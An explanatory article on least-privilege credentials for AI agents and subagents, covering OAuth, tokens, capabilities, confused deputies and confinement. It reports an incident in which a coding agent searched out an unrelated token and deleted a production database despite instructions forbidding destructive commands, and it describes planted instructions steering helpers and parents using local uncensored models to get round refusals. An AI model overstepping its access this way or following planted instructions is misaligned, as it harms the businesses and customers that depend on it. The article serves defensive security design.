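# Least-privilege credentials for AI agents and the processes they start

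## Credentials, agents and the processes they start

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading files, querying a database or sending a message, and ordinary software carries them out. Many of these actions use services that require a login, so the agent needs credentials, which are data that a service accepts as proof of permission. Agents also start other agents and programs to do part of the work, and these helpers either get their own credentials or use the agent's. A least-privilege credential covers only what one job requires. The principle dates from the 1970s, but an agent decides what to do and which helpers to start as it runs, so nobody can tell from the code beforehand how much access a job will need.

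For example, a software engineer's agent might be able to read and write 200 code repositories (a repository is a project's files and their history), query the company's sales database, and send email from the engineer's account. When the engineer asks what one repository does, the agent (the parent) starts a helper (its subagent) to read it and write a summary. The subagent only needs read access to that repository, but the credentials it receives determine whether it can do more.

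### Keys, tokens and OAuth

The simplest credential is an API key. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. The service generates a long string, a developer copies it into the agent's settings, and the agent sends it with each request. NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026), a post on agent identity from the US standards institute, criticizes these keys because they work for anyone who obtains them and give broad access to the service, with no finer limits. The second criticism is a little too general, since some services issue narrower keys. But a key typically works until someone cancels it, and NIST reports that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

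People who wanted one application to use their account on another service used to give the application that account's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this: the application has to store the password, it gets far more access than it needs, the owner cannot revoke one application's access without revoking access for all of them, and a break-in at any one of them exposes everything the password protects. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that stands for a particular scope (the operations and resources that a credential covers) and a particular lifetime.

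The standard has four roles. In the example, the engineer is the resource owner, who can grant access, and the agent is the client, the application that makes the requests. The resource server hosts the repositories. The authorization server checks who the engineer is, obtains the engineer's approval and issues the token. The two servers may be the same machine or separate ones. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats an agent that calls outside services as a client like any other.

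In the usual sequence, the agent sends the engineer's browser to the authorization server. The engineer logs in there and approves the request, so the agent never sees the password. The authorization server sends back a code, which the agent exchanges for an access token. The agent presents that token to the resource server with each request. The agent may also receive a refresh token, which it sends only to the authorization server, to get new access tokens of the same or narrower scope.

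Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the companion standard on bearer tokens, includes a sample response containing a refresh token and an access token that lasts 3,600 seconds. A thief who copies the access token has access for an hour, or possibly much longer if they also copy the refresh token. A parent agent can just as easily give a helper access by copying the token to it, and the token won't show that it was shared.

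An access token can be a meaningless string that the service looks up, or it can carry its own information in a form the service can verify. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) specifies a common format for the second kind. A signed JWT has three blocks of text separated by periods: a header that names the signing method, a set of claims, and the signature. Each claim is a name with a value. The most important claims for agents are the issuer, the subject (whom the token is about), the audience (the only service that should accept it) and the expiry time. A service must reject a token whose audience claim does not include that service. It must also reject an expired token, though it may allow a few minutes for differences between clocks. All of these claims are optional, so a JWT with no expiry time is still a valid JWT.

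The signature lets the service detect any change to a claim, such as a later expiry time. It does not hide the claims, which anyone can decode, or prevent copying, so a signed token can still be a bearer token.

### From a credential to a tool call

A language model only produces text. Tool calls work because a surrounding program, called a harness, lists the available tools for the model, scans the model's output for a request in an agreed format, and carries out the request.

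Suppose the parent in the example wants to open a file. The model writes a request that names a file-reading tool, the repository and the path. The harness looks up the credential for the code host, puts it in the header of a web request after the words "Authorization: Bearer", and sends the request. The resource server checks the token. If the token covers the file, the server returns the contents, and the harness adds them to the model's context, the text the model works from. The server returns the error "invalid_token" if the token has expired, or "insufficient_scope" if it is valid but doesn't cover the file. Many tools, as South notes, are wrappers around existing APIs, so the request the server receives may look like one from any other application. The model never has to see the token, and the server's check does not depend on which model wrote the request.

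Having a tool is different from having permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, makes this distinction. A harness can offer the model an email tool without holding a credential that works for email, or hold a powerful credential that none of its current tools use.

The harness gets its credentials in several ways. A developer can paste in an API key, or a user can approve access through OAuth. A company can register the agent as a client, which lets the agent obtain tokens for itself without involving a user. An agent that runs on an engineer's laptop under the engineer's account can often use the logins already there.

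### Subagents, subprocesses and remote agents

A helper can run inside the parent agent's own program. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, describes such subagents as of July 2026. Each subagent has its own context and instructions and returns only its results to the main conversation. If its definition doesn't list tools, it inherits all of the parent's, so by default it has the same access as the parent. It also runs on the parent's model unless the definition names another. A short tool list can make a subagent read-only, as with Claude Code's built-in subagent for searching code, but the same harness that makes the parent's calls enforces that list.

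The parent can instead start a subprocess, a separate program on the same machine. The subprocess has its own memory, but by default it runs under the parent's user account, so it can open the same files. It also starts with a copy of the parent's environment variables, where developers often keep keys. NIST warns that an agent with a local user account can impersonate the user and act with broad access. A program that this agent starts can do the same unless someone confines it. One measure NIST suggests is a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container.

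A remote agent runs as a service on another machine, perhaps at another company, and the parent reaches it over a network. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, one standard for such exchanges, lets agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, the caller gets a card that describes the remote agent and how to authenticate to it, a task number, and the states through which the task passes. The caller does not get the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The parent's credentials cross the network only if the parent sends them, but the remote agent may hold credentials of its own, which the parent can neither see nor limit.

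The access of the helper in the example depends heavily on where it runs. Inside the parent's program, one missing line of configuration would give it access to the email tool. As an unconfined subprocess, it can access every file in the engineer's account. As a remote agent with no other source of access, it cannot read a private repository until the parent sends it the files or a token.

### Uncensored local models

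Which model a helper uses is a separate choice from where it runs. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run these open-weight models. Most are trained to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help breaking into a computer. An uncensored local model is an open-weight model that runs on the user's own hardware and has no trained refusals, either because someone removed them or because its developers never added any.

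Calling a local model takes little work. A small server program loads the weights and listens at an address on the same machine, and the parent's harness sends it a prompt and receives text back. The parent can also start a command-line program that loads the model, prints an answer and exits. A parent might use a local model because local computation is cheap, because the code must not leave the machine, or because its own model refuses part of the job.

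A model that only returns text in this way has no tools and needs no credentials. To make it a full subagent, somebody has to run a harness that offers it tools and carries out its requests. The harness may be the parent's own program, a subprocess, or a program on another machine that the user owns. The model's access to the code host comes from the harness and whatever the harness's user account can reach, since the weights contain no key. The same is true of a model with its refusals intact.

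### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) when many users shared one large machine. One of its eight design principles is least privilege, which says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. They added that the principle leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse, and they compared it to the military's need-to-know. They offered all eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

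Another of the eight principles is that the default should be no access, with explicit permission for each exception. Helpers on the same machine have the opposite default. A Claude Code subagent with no tool list gets every tool, and a subprocess gets its parent's account and environment. Someone has to remove the excess access, and forgetting to do so produces no error because the helper still works.

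Agents also make it harder to determine what access is "necessary to complete the job". Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when someone grants it access, and it may discover only halfway through that it needs another resource. Either the grant has to cover more than the initial plan calls for, or the agent has to ask for more access later. Summarising one repository is one of the easiest cases because the task specifies the resource, though even there the code may depend on a library in another repository.

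### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways for one party, the helper, to act for another, the user. Under impersonation, a service that receives the token cannot tell the helper from the user. Under delegation, the service can see that the helper has its own identity and is acting for the user. Strictly, the two differ only in whose identity the service sees, so an impersonation token can also be narrow, short-lived or single-use. Writing on agents usually combines identity and scope, using "impersonation" for passing on the user's own token and "delegation" for giving the helper a separate, smaller grant. The grant is everything that the parent permits the helper to do.

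Letting an agent impersonate its user is easy and common. South finds that agents often act indistinguishably from their users, so nobody can establish afterwards who did what. The software company Red Hat built a demonstration of the alternative, in which an agent's effective permissions are the overlap between what the user may see and what the agent's configuration allows. The agent therefore cannot give users access to anything they couldn't open themselves. One user, Bob, can open three of five documents by himself, because he has finance and administration rights and one document is public. Through a summarising agent configured for finance and engineering, he can open two.

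The overlap rule does not limit an agent's access to what its task requires. The engineer in the running example has access to all 200 repositories, so a summarising agent configured for all 200 would get access to all of them, even if the job requires only one. To achieve least privilege, the parent, or a service acting on its behalf, must add a limit for this particular job.

The possibilities for the helper look like this, on the assumption that it can reach no credentials other than those it receives:

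| What the helper receives | What it can do directly | Whom the service's log can name |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's own tokens | Read and write 200 repositories, query the sales database, send email | The engineer |
| A narrow token in the engineer's name | Read one repository | The engineer |
| A separate grant to the helper | Read one repository | The helper, acting for the engineer |

By a crude count, the engineer's own tokens carry 402 permissions, two for each of 200 repositories (read and write) plus one each for the database and email. The job needs only one. With those tokens, a helper that misunderstands its task or follows an instruction planted in a file could overwrite code in the other 199 repositories or email the sales figures to a stranger, and the records would show the engineer doing it. With the separate grant, the services refuse those requests.

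The helper can still read everything in the one repository, including any password a developer left there, and it can write a false summary. Its permission, meaning what it may do directly with its credentials, is small. Its authority, which also includes what it can bring about through others, may be larger, because the summary goes back to a parent that can still write to 200 repositories, query the database and send email.

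## The argument that narrow credentials limit harm

The usual argument for narrow credentials is that a program cannot misuse access it does not have. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues give the example of a bank account in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from an industry group called the Decentralized Identity Foundation. If an agent only needs to check a balance, its owner should not give it permission to spend money. Without that permission, the agent cannot spend any "even if it tries".

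The short version of this argument leaves out several conditions it depends on. Adding them gives the containment argument, which has six premises. In those premises, "the harm" means whatever serious harm the owner wants to rule out, such as the loss of code in the other 199 repositories.

1. The harm requires an action that some service allows only with a credential.
2. The subagent has no credential except its grant.
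3. The grant is narrower than what the parent holds, and the subagent cannot widen it.
4. Every service checks the grant on every request.
5. The actions that the grant permits cannot do serious harm, alone or in combination.
6. No party with more permissions acts on the subagent's requests or output in a way that does the harm for it.

It follows that any harm the subagent does stays within its grant, whatever its values.

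The reasoning is valid. Suppose that the subagent caused the harm. Then some service carried out a request that needed a credential (premise 1). If the subagent sent the request, it used its grant (premise 2), the grant had kept its original limits (premise 3), and the service enforced those limits (premise 4). The request was therefore permitted, and permitted actions cannot do the harm (premise 5). If someone else sent the request, using a permission that the subagent lacks, premise 6 is false.

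For this to work, "more permissions" in premise 6 has to mean any permission the subagent lacks. Even a second helper that can only send email could mail out whatever the first helper read. Premise 5 mentions combinations because limiting each agent separately does not limit the task as a whole. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user wants one item, but the agent lets two helpers buy one each.

### No premise about the subagent's training

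None of the six premises depends on which model the subagent runs, so if they hold for a carefully trained model, they hold equally for an uncensored local one. This is the argument's main attraction, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will do.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that training a model to refuse makes it propose unauthorized actions less often but guarantees nothing about any particular action. They add that training rewards a stand-in for what the designers want, and that agents sometimes satisfy the stand-in while defeating its purpose. They therefore want the authorization check outside the model. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, likewise argue for building least privilege into the system instead of relying on the model's behavior.

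The subagent's values matter again if a premise fails. For example, if a forgotten key sits in a configuration file, premise 2 is false, and much then depends on whether the subagent looks for keys. Premise 6 also concerns the behavior of whoever reads the subagent's output. In the running example, the reader is the parent, which also runs on a language model, so the engineer can stop worrying about the subagent's training only by relying on the parent's.

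### Permission and authority

Premise 6 depends on the difference between a helper's permissions and its authority, which also includes what the helper can cause through others. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro draw this distinction for computer programs in general.

Their example uses two programs, Alice and Bob, and /etc/passwd, a file that lists the accounts on a Unix machine. Alice has permission to read the file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Alice acts as Bob's proxy, and Bob has authority to read the file although Bob's permissions have not changed. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) describes the same arrangement for writing, which requires that Bob has permission to talk to Alice, that Alice has permission to write to the file, and that Alice writes whatever Bob requests. An administrator can look up both permissions in the system's settings,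 but the third condition depends on Alice's behavior.

A narrow token provides least permission, but Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege means least permission or least authority, and they think the difference is enormous.

Miller also works out which of these quantities anyone can calculate. Listing Bob's current permissions is trivial, but Miller classes every analysis that stops at permissions as unsafe, because it would miss what Bob gets through Alice. The quantity of interest is Bob's eventual authority (EA). Calculating it exactly is intractable, because it depends on what programs will do. An analyst can instead calculate a larger set and check that the harm lies outside it. Miller gives two such sets:

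EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

The topology-based bound, TA, follows every permitted connection and assumes that each program along the way passes on everything it can. The behavior-based bound, BA, is smaller because it accounts for what some programs will not do. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and their bounds.

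In the running example, the helper currently has one permission, to read one repository. TA lists 402, because the helper can send text to a parent that holds all 402 permissions. Getting a lower figure requires knowing something about the parent's behavior. That is feasible for the programs in Miller and Shapiro's examples, such as a forwarder a few lines long that relays Bob's messages to a third program until Alice tells it to stop. But the parent's behavior comes from a language model, and nobody can read the weights and rule out that some summary would lead it to overwrite a file. Ordinary code could still lower the figure, for instance if the harness withheld the email and write tools while the parent worked with the summary, then deleted the summary from the parent's context.

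### Ambient authority

Premise 2 is about credentials, but a program can also have access that nobody handed to it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, where "authority" means the ability to access a resource and "ambient" means that the program exercises it without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world where doors have no keys and open by themselves for the right people. On Unix, for example, a program asks to open a file by name without presenting a credential, and the operating system decides whether to allow it based on the user account the program runs under.

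Two Unix commands for copying a file show the difference. With "cp foo.txt bar.txt", the user's command shell gives cp two file names. cp has to open the files itself, so it needs access to every file that the user might name. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the shell opens both files and passes them to cat already open. Miller and Shapiro point out that cat needs only these two open files. In practice cat still runs with all of the user's access, because Unix gives that access to every program the user runs.

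Like `cat`, a helper that the parent starts as an ordinary subprocess can open the engineer's files, including any that contain keys, even if the parent gives it a token for only one repository. Premise 2 must therefore exclude both ambient authority and spare credentials, and a narrow token removes neither.

It also matters who can send messages to the helper. Miller and colleagues contrast keys, which a holder can copy for anybody, with object capabilities. An object capability is a reference that both identifies a thing and permits its holder to use it. A program can pass one only to a program it can already reach, so withholding a connection between two programs is enough to keep one from giving the other a capability. Keys offer no such control. Bearer tokens resemble keys because they are text, so anyone who can send the helper text can send it a token.

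Miller and Shapiro call a program a controlled subject if its user starts it fresh and supplies every connection it has. They compare it to a pocket calculator, which people will trust with financial data even if they distrust the manufacturer, because they can see that no wires come out of it. A service that was already running is uncontrolled, because the user cannot tell what else it is connected to. A parent can get close to the calculator case by starting a new process in a strict sandbox, but a remote agent is uncontrolled.

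### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case in which only premise 6 fails. It happened in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The company also had the compiler collect statistics on the use of language features in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX, including the billing records in (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because it had the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

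The user never had permission to write to the billing file. The operating system applied its rules to the request correctly. The user could do nothing dangerous directly, and all of the damage came through a program with more permissions.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could reject file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could reject names in SYSX, but that directory name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to files in it. It could reject only (SYSX)BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two sources of permission to use, but some applications turned out to need more than two, and there were powers besides file access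 to consider.

In Hardy's account, the problem was that the compiler had permissions from both the user and its license and could not specify which to use. In his preferred fix, the user passes the compiler a capability that both identifies the output file and permits writing to it. The compiler holds a separate capability for the statistics file. A user who cannot write to the billing file has no capability for it to pass on, so the attack fails without any check of file names.

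The same thing can happen with agents. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message asks for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance subagent without preserving the read-only limit, and the payment service accepts the subagent's valid credential. Programs that relay requests under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, can also become confused deputies.

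Hardy's repair only partly works for agents. If the helper asks the parent to open a particular file, the parent's harness can send that request with the helper's token, and the code host will refuse anything outside the one repository that token covers. But the helper mostly returns a summary, which the parent uses to decide what to do with its own permissions. Suppose the summary blames a bug on a library in a second repository, and the parent edits the library. The parent is doing its job, but it would make the same edit if the helper had invented the bug. The helper never requested the edit, so the harness has no separate request to send with the narrower token.

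Surapani and colleagues write that confused deputies cannot arise under strict object capabilities. Miller and colleagues more carefully rule out only the common kind, in which someone names a resource they are not allowed to use. They say that removing ambient authority makes other confusion avoidable but does not guarantee that a program will avoid it. Their version fits the parent better, because the parent legitimately holds the permission it misuses. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) gave the first formal definition of a program's freedom from confused deputy attacks. It related this to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data, such as a false summary, can influence protected operations.

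### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a program whose access is already narrow. A customer calls a service that may be untrustworthy, and the system blocks all unauthorized access. The service can still harm the customer by doing the job wrong or by leaking the data the customer gave it. Lampson knows of no general technical solution to faulty work short of certifying the program, though the customer at least has the wrong output as evidence. A leak generally leaves no sign, and Lampson calls the problem of preventing leaks the confinement problem.

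The service can leak the data in many ways. It can remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file that its owner can read, or send a message to its owner's program. It can encode a few bits in the bill for its work. It can open and close a shared file so that another program can read the data one bit at a time. It can also send information by varying how heavily it loads the machine. Lampson calls this a covert channel because nobody intended the load to carry information.

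A program that keeps no memory between calls and never calls another program cannot leak information, but Lampson considers such isolation quite impractical. The alternative is to let a confined program call another program only if that program is trusted or also confined. Under this rule, every tool and further helper that a confined subagent can reach must be trusted or confined too.

Lampson treats confinement as a constraint imposed on a program when it runs. Like the containment argument, confinement does not depend on what the program is like. But it aims to stop a program from sending information to anyone *except its caller*. Even a perfectly confined helper returns its summary to the parent, and Lampson's rules do not limit what the parent does with it.

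### Why tokens cannot secure premise 6

A token determines which requests a service will accept from its holder. If a helper's misleading summary leads the parent agent to overwrite a file, the parent sends the service its own token, which is valid and covers the file. Making the helper's token narrower or shorter-lived would not prevent this, because the request doesn't use that token. Proving that permissions can only shrink along a delegation chain would not help either, because the parent is using permissions it never passed on.

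Rules against passing on access have a similar problem. Karp observes in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that people who may not delegate and cannot share their credentials can still proxy requests. Bucci and colleagues think that only the most restrictive environments can prevent sharing and proxying. Such rules may even widen access. In one of Karp's examples, someone who may query and update a database wants to use a half-trusted program that only needs to query it. If the rules forbid further delegation, that person may be tempted to give the program the full credential. Binding a token to a secret key would stop a thief from using a copy of the token, but the rightful holder could still proxy requests for others.

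The remaining options are to restrict what the subagent can communicate or what the recipient can do with it. Miller and Shapiro build a one-way connection between two programs that carries only whole numbers, so it cannot transfer permissions. A parent could similarly accept only a number or a yes-or-no answer from its subagent. That would keep planted instructions out, but Zhou and Zhang point out that one word can be enough to cause harm. If the question is whether someone has approved a confidential draft for release, a false "yes" sends it out. The parent's developer would have to make sure that none of the subagent's possible answers leads to such harm. This is much harder with free text, and a local model's output can mislead a parent in ways that no format check will catch.

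### The six premises in the running example

Suppose the parent obtains a token that grants read access to one repository for an hour, and passes it to a helper that runs as an ordinary subprocess on the engineer's laptop. The goal is to prevent anyone from overwriting code in the other 199 repositories or emailing the sales figures to a stranger.

| Premise | Does the narrow token secure it? | What else it depends on |
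|---|---|---|
| 1. The harm needs a credential | No | Which harm is at issue |
| 2. The subagent has no other credential | No | What the helper can reach from the engineer's account |
| 3. The grant is narrower and cannot be widened | Yes | Whether the code host offers tokens for a single repository |
| 4. Every service checks every request | Partly | Whether the services enforce the limits in the token |
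| 5. Permitted actions cannot do serious harm | Partly | What the repository contains |
| 6. Nobody else does the harm for the subagent | No | What the parent and the engineer do with the summary |

Only premise 3 is settled once the parent has the token. Premise 1 holds for the two harms in the example, but it would fail for a harm that requires no credential, such as the helper deleting files on the laptop.

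Premise 2 is probably false in this setup, because the helper starts with a copy of the parent's environment variables and may find the engineer's own tokens there. A sandbox could fix that. Premise 4, which security engineers call complete mediation, probably holds for requests to the code host but does not hold for local copies. If the engineer has downloaded some of the other repositories to the laptop, the helper can alter those copies without a token, and the engineer may later upload the changes.

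One failure can also cause another. The helper is permitted to read the repository, but if a developer left the sales database password in it, the helper now has a credential outside its grant. Premise 2 is then false, even if it was true when the helper started a few seconds earlier.

Premise 6 is in doubt whenever the parent acts on its own in response to the summary. The engineer could have the parent only display the summary, not act on it with its 402 permissions. The engineer is then the party with more permissions, and if the summary recommends a change to the other repositories, premise 6 depends on whether the engineer checks the recommendation before following it.

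## How narrowly a credential can be scoped, and for how long

In the running example, premise 3 holds because the code host issues tokens for reading a single repository. Many services don't issue credentials that narrow. A credential can be limited in six separate ways: which service accepts it, which actions it allows, on which resources, with which parameter values, how many times, and until when. It can be strictly limited in one of these ways and unrestricted in the rest.

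### Six limits on one grant

The table below applies the limits one after another to the engineer's 402 permissions.

| Limit | What expresses it | The helper's grant | Permissions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | The audience claim of a signed token | Only the code host accepts it | 400 |
| Action | An OAuth scope | Read, not write | 200 |
| Resource | Rich Authorization Requests, or a cloud session policy | One repository | 1 |
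| Parameter values | Extra fields in the same request, or policy conditions | Only the main branch | Part of 1 |
| Number of calls | No standard OAuth field | 300 requests | The same part, 300 times |
| Time | The token's expiry time | 15 minutes | The same part, for 15 minutes |

Limiting a credential's audience works only if every service outside that audience rejects it. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno et al., 2026) describes a break-in at the hosting company Railway in October 2026, in which the attacker stole a credential that build servers used for jobs such as uploading finished builds. Railway intended the credential only for that work, but the internal system that scheduled builds also accepted it, which let the attacker read records of other builds, including some of the variables passed to them. The attacker also used the credential to copy the code for many of Railway's own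 services. Builds also used read-only tokens for a single repository, much like the helper's token in the running example, and a thief with one of those could have copied only that repository.

An OAuth scope is a short string, such as "read", whose meaning the service defines. If the code host defines "read" as access to everything the user can read, the helper gets 200 repositories. Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 extension of OAuth, lets the client send a structured description instead. The helper's grant might look like this:

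```
{
  "type": "repository_access",
  "locations": ["code-host"],
  "actions": ["read"],
  "identifier": "repository-17",
  "branches": ["main"]
}
```

The extension defines the first four fields. The code host would have to define the "branches" field and the "repository_access" type. The authorization server must refuse types it does not recognize, so a client cannot get a finer limit by inventing a type.

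Cloud providers have a similar mechanism, the session policy. A company gives its agents a role with fairly broad access. When a task starts, a program requests temporary credentials for that role and attaches a policy for the task. The credentials allow only what both the role and the policy allow. If the company kept its repositories in cloud storage, the policy could limit the agent to reading one folder. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends a session policy for each task, with credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes. It also suggests restricting access by resource tag, region, time of day and the network a request comes from.

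Parameter values matter most for actions like payments. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues contrast permission to use a bank's transfer operation with permission to transfer $100 to Bob. OAuth, as services commonly use it, grants the broader permission even when the user wanted only the specific transfer. Listing allowed values in advance helps only if somebody already knows them. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which sets out the same proposal, gives the example "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase". Nobody knows the amount until the agent has read the balance, so no fixed scope can specify it. PAuth treats the user's task as the authorization, permits only the operations that follow from it, and leaves no permission in place afterwards.

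### The service sets the finest scope

An agent's developer can only choose among the limits that a service offers. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) counted the methods (operations a program can call) and scopes of ten popular services. Gmail has 79 methods and 10 scopes, Slack has 247 and 84, and Google's storage service has 81 and only 5. An agent that needs a single storage method therefore has to take one of five scopes, each covering a group of methods.

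Some companies are splitting broad permissions into narrower ones. Cloudflare (2026) offers a permission that allows ending users' sessions but not changing an organization's other settings. The hosting company Qovery (2026) introduced tokens with permissions for individual actions, citing AI agents as one reason. Under its older roles, a token that could modify an environment could often delete it too. Qovery says a person can judge in the moment whether using the extra access is safe, but an agent cannot.

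A company can limit an agent more narrowly than the service's finest scope allows by putting its own program between the agent and the service. The program holds the broad credential, checks each request against narrower rules, and forwards only the permitted ones. Premise 2 then requires that the agent cannot reach the broad credential, and premise 4 requires that no request can bypass the program.

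Without such a program, a limit the user approved can be missing from the token. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user approves sending one summary to Alice, and the system records the approval correctly but then issues a credential that permits sending any mail. If the agent writes to Bob, the mail service accepts the credential and delivers the message. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build harnesses. The audited frameworks could limit which tools a model was offered, but by default they did not authorize each call. Developers who want to limit parameter values usually have to build the check themselves.

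### The PocketOS deletion

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane gives the founder's account of an incident at PocketOS, which makes reservation and customer-record software for car rental companies. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

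Crane's company had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for every other operation in Railway's API. One request took nine seconds to delete the production database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

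The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* still described the company as running on the old backup. Crane announced on April 27 that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway confirmed that the customer had all of it back.

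In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the API ran deletions immediately and irreversibly, although the company's website gave users 48 hours to undo them. Railway then added the 48-hour delay to the API. People had needed the delay as well as agents, because on April 13 another customer had deleted the wrong volume and lost production data. A Railway employee replied that the API's delete operation was immediate and permanent (support thread *Postgress volume lost*, 2026).

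Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab answers that Railway already had narrower tokens, for one workspace or one project, but that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious, and PocketOS ended up with the broadest kind. Crane overstates the case, since the tokens did differ in reach, but the narrower ones might not have helped. Railway's *Public API* documentation divides tokens by account, workspace and environment, not by operation. If the domains belonged to the production environment, the narrowest token for managing them would have covered the environment that contained the database.

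Railway's OAuth tokens distinguish levels of access. *Scopes & User Consent* lists scopes for viewers, members and administrators, but none for domains alone. In *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, the user brezzy1337 reported that a token could create services but not delete them. A Railway employee replied that it must be an OAuth token, which needs an administrator's scope to delete, and that personal tokens are exempt from that check.

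Limiting the token to domains would have prevented the deletion even after the agent found the token. The 48-hour delay leaves the token's scope unchanged but makes the worst action it allows reversible, which helps with premise 5.

### What a short lifetime does

A time limit on a stolen token caps the number of actions someone can take with it at their rate of action multiplied by the time left. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports 17,600 actions by AI agents in an intrusion between July 9 and 13, 2026. Over about 108 hours, that averages 163 an hour, or one every 22 seconds.

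| Time the token works | Actions at 163 an hour |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 |
| 15 minutes | 41 |
| 1 hour | 163 |
| 10 hours | 1,630 |
| 30 days | about 117,000 |

A 15-minute token stolen at a random moment has an average of 7.5 minutes left, enough for about 20 actions. These figures are rough because agents can act in bursts, and several can share a token and work at the same time.

Most of the 17,600 actions failed, and the intruding models got in by trying many paths. Short token lifetimes are most effective against this kind of attack, because the token may expire before the attacker finds a use for it. They do almost nothing against an agent that already holds a fresh token and knows which request to send, since one request can be enough, as it was at PocketOS.

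Even so, a short lifetime might have saved PocketOS's database, because the token was left over from earlier work on domains. If it had expired an hour after PocketOS created it, it would probably no longer have worked when the agent found it. If someone had given the agent a new token with the same scope for its task that Friday, a 15-minute limit would have made no difference.

Expiry also helps only if the thief cannot get a replacement. In the Railway breach, the attacker broke into the build system at 07:28 and then obtained the build credential. Railway revoked it at 17:28, so it may have worked for almost ten hours. With 15-minute credentials, the attacker would have had to return to the build machine about 40 times to keep access for that long. They could have done so until Railway fixed the flaw that let them read the machine's files.

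A token's lifetime can also affect how soon revocation takes effect. According to Railway, deleting an ordinary API token takes effect immediately, but revoking an application's OAuth access immediately stops only its refresh token. Access tokens already issued keep working for up to an hour, long enough for another 163 actions at the July rate.

### A key for each task

Ideally, a credential would stop working when the job is done. If the helper finishes its summary in 4 minutes with a token that lasts an hour, the token still works for another 56 minutes, long enough for 152 actions at the July rate. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes correct authorization of each call from least privilege over a grant's whole life. Every request made with the helper's token can be correctly authorized even though the token violates least privilege by outlasting the task.

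With a per-task key, the harness obtains a new credential when a task starts and revokes it when the task ends. The company can cancel a leaked key without interrupting other work, and it can use the service's log to trace each request to a task. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, contrasts this kind of arrangement with the usual one, in which an agent permanently holds credentials for every tool its role might need.

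A per-task key still needs an expiry time as a backstop, because the end of a task can be hard to detect if the helper crashes or starts work that continues without it. The key also has to be much narrower in scope than the credential the harness used to obtain it, and the helper must not be able to access that stronger credential.

### Time limits and call budgets

A call budget limits how many times a credential can be used. A script that sends ten requests a second could make 9,000 during the life of a 15-minute token, but a budget of 300 would stop it after 30 seconds. An agent working at the July rate would make only 41 requests before the token expired, well under the budget. A grant can have both a call budget and an expiry time, which limit different kinds of misuse.

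Ordinary rate limits are too loose for this purpose. To protect its API from misuse, Railway limits Pro customers to 10,000 requests an hour, which is 61 times the July rate.

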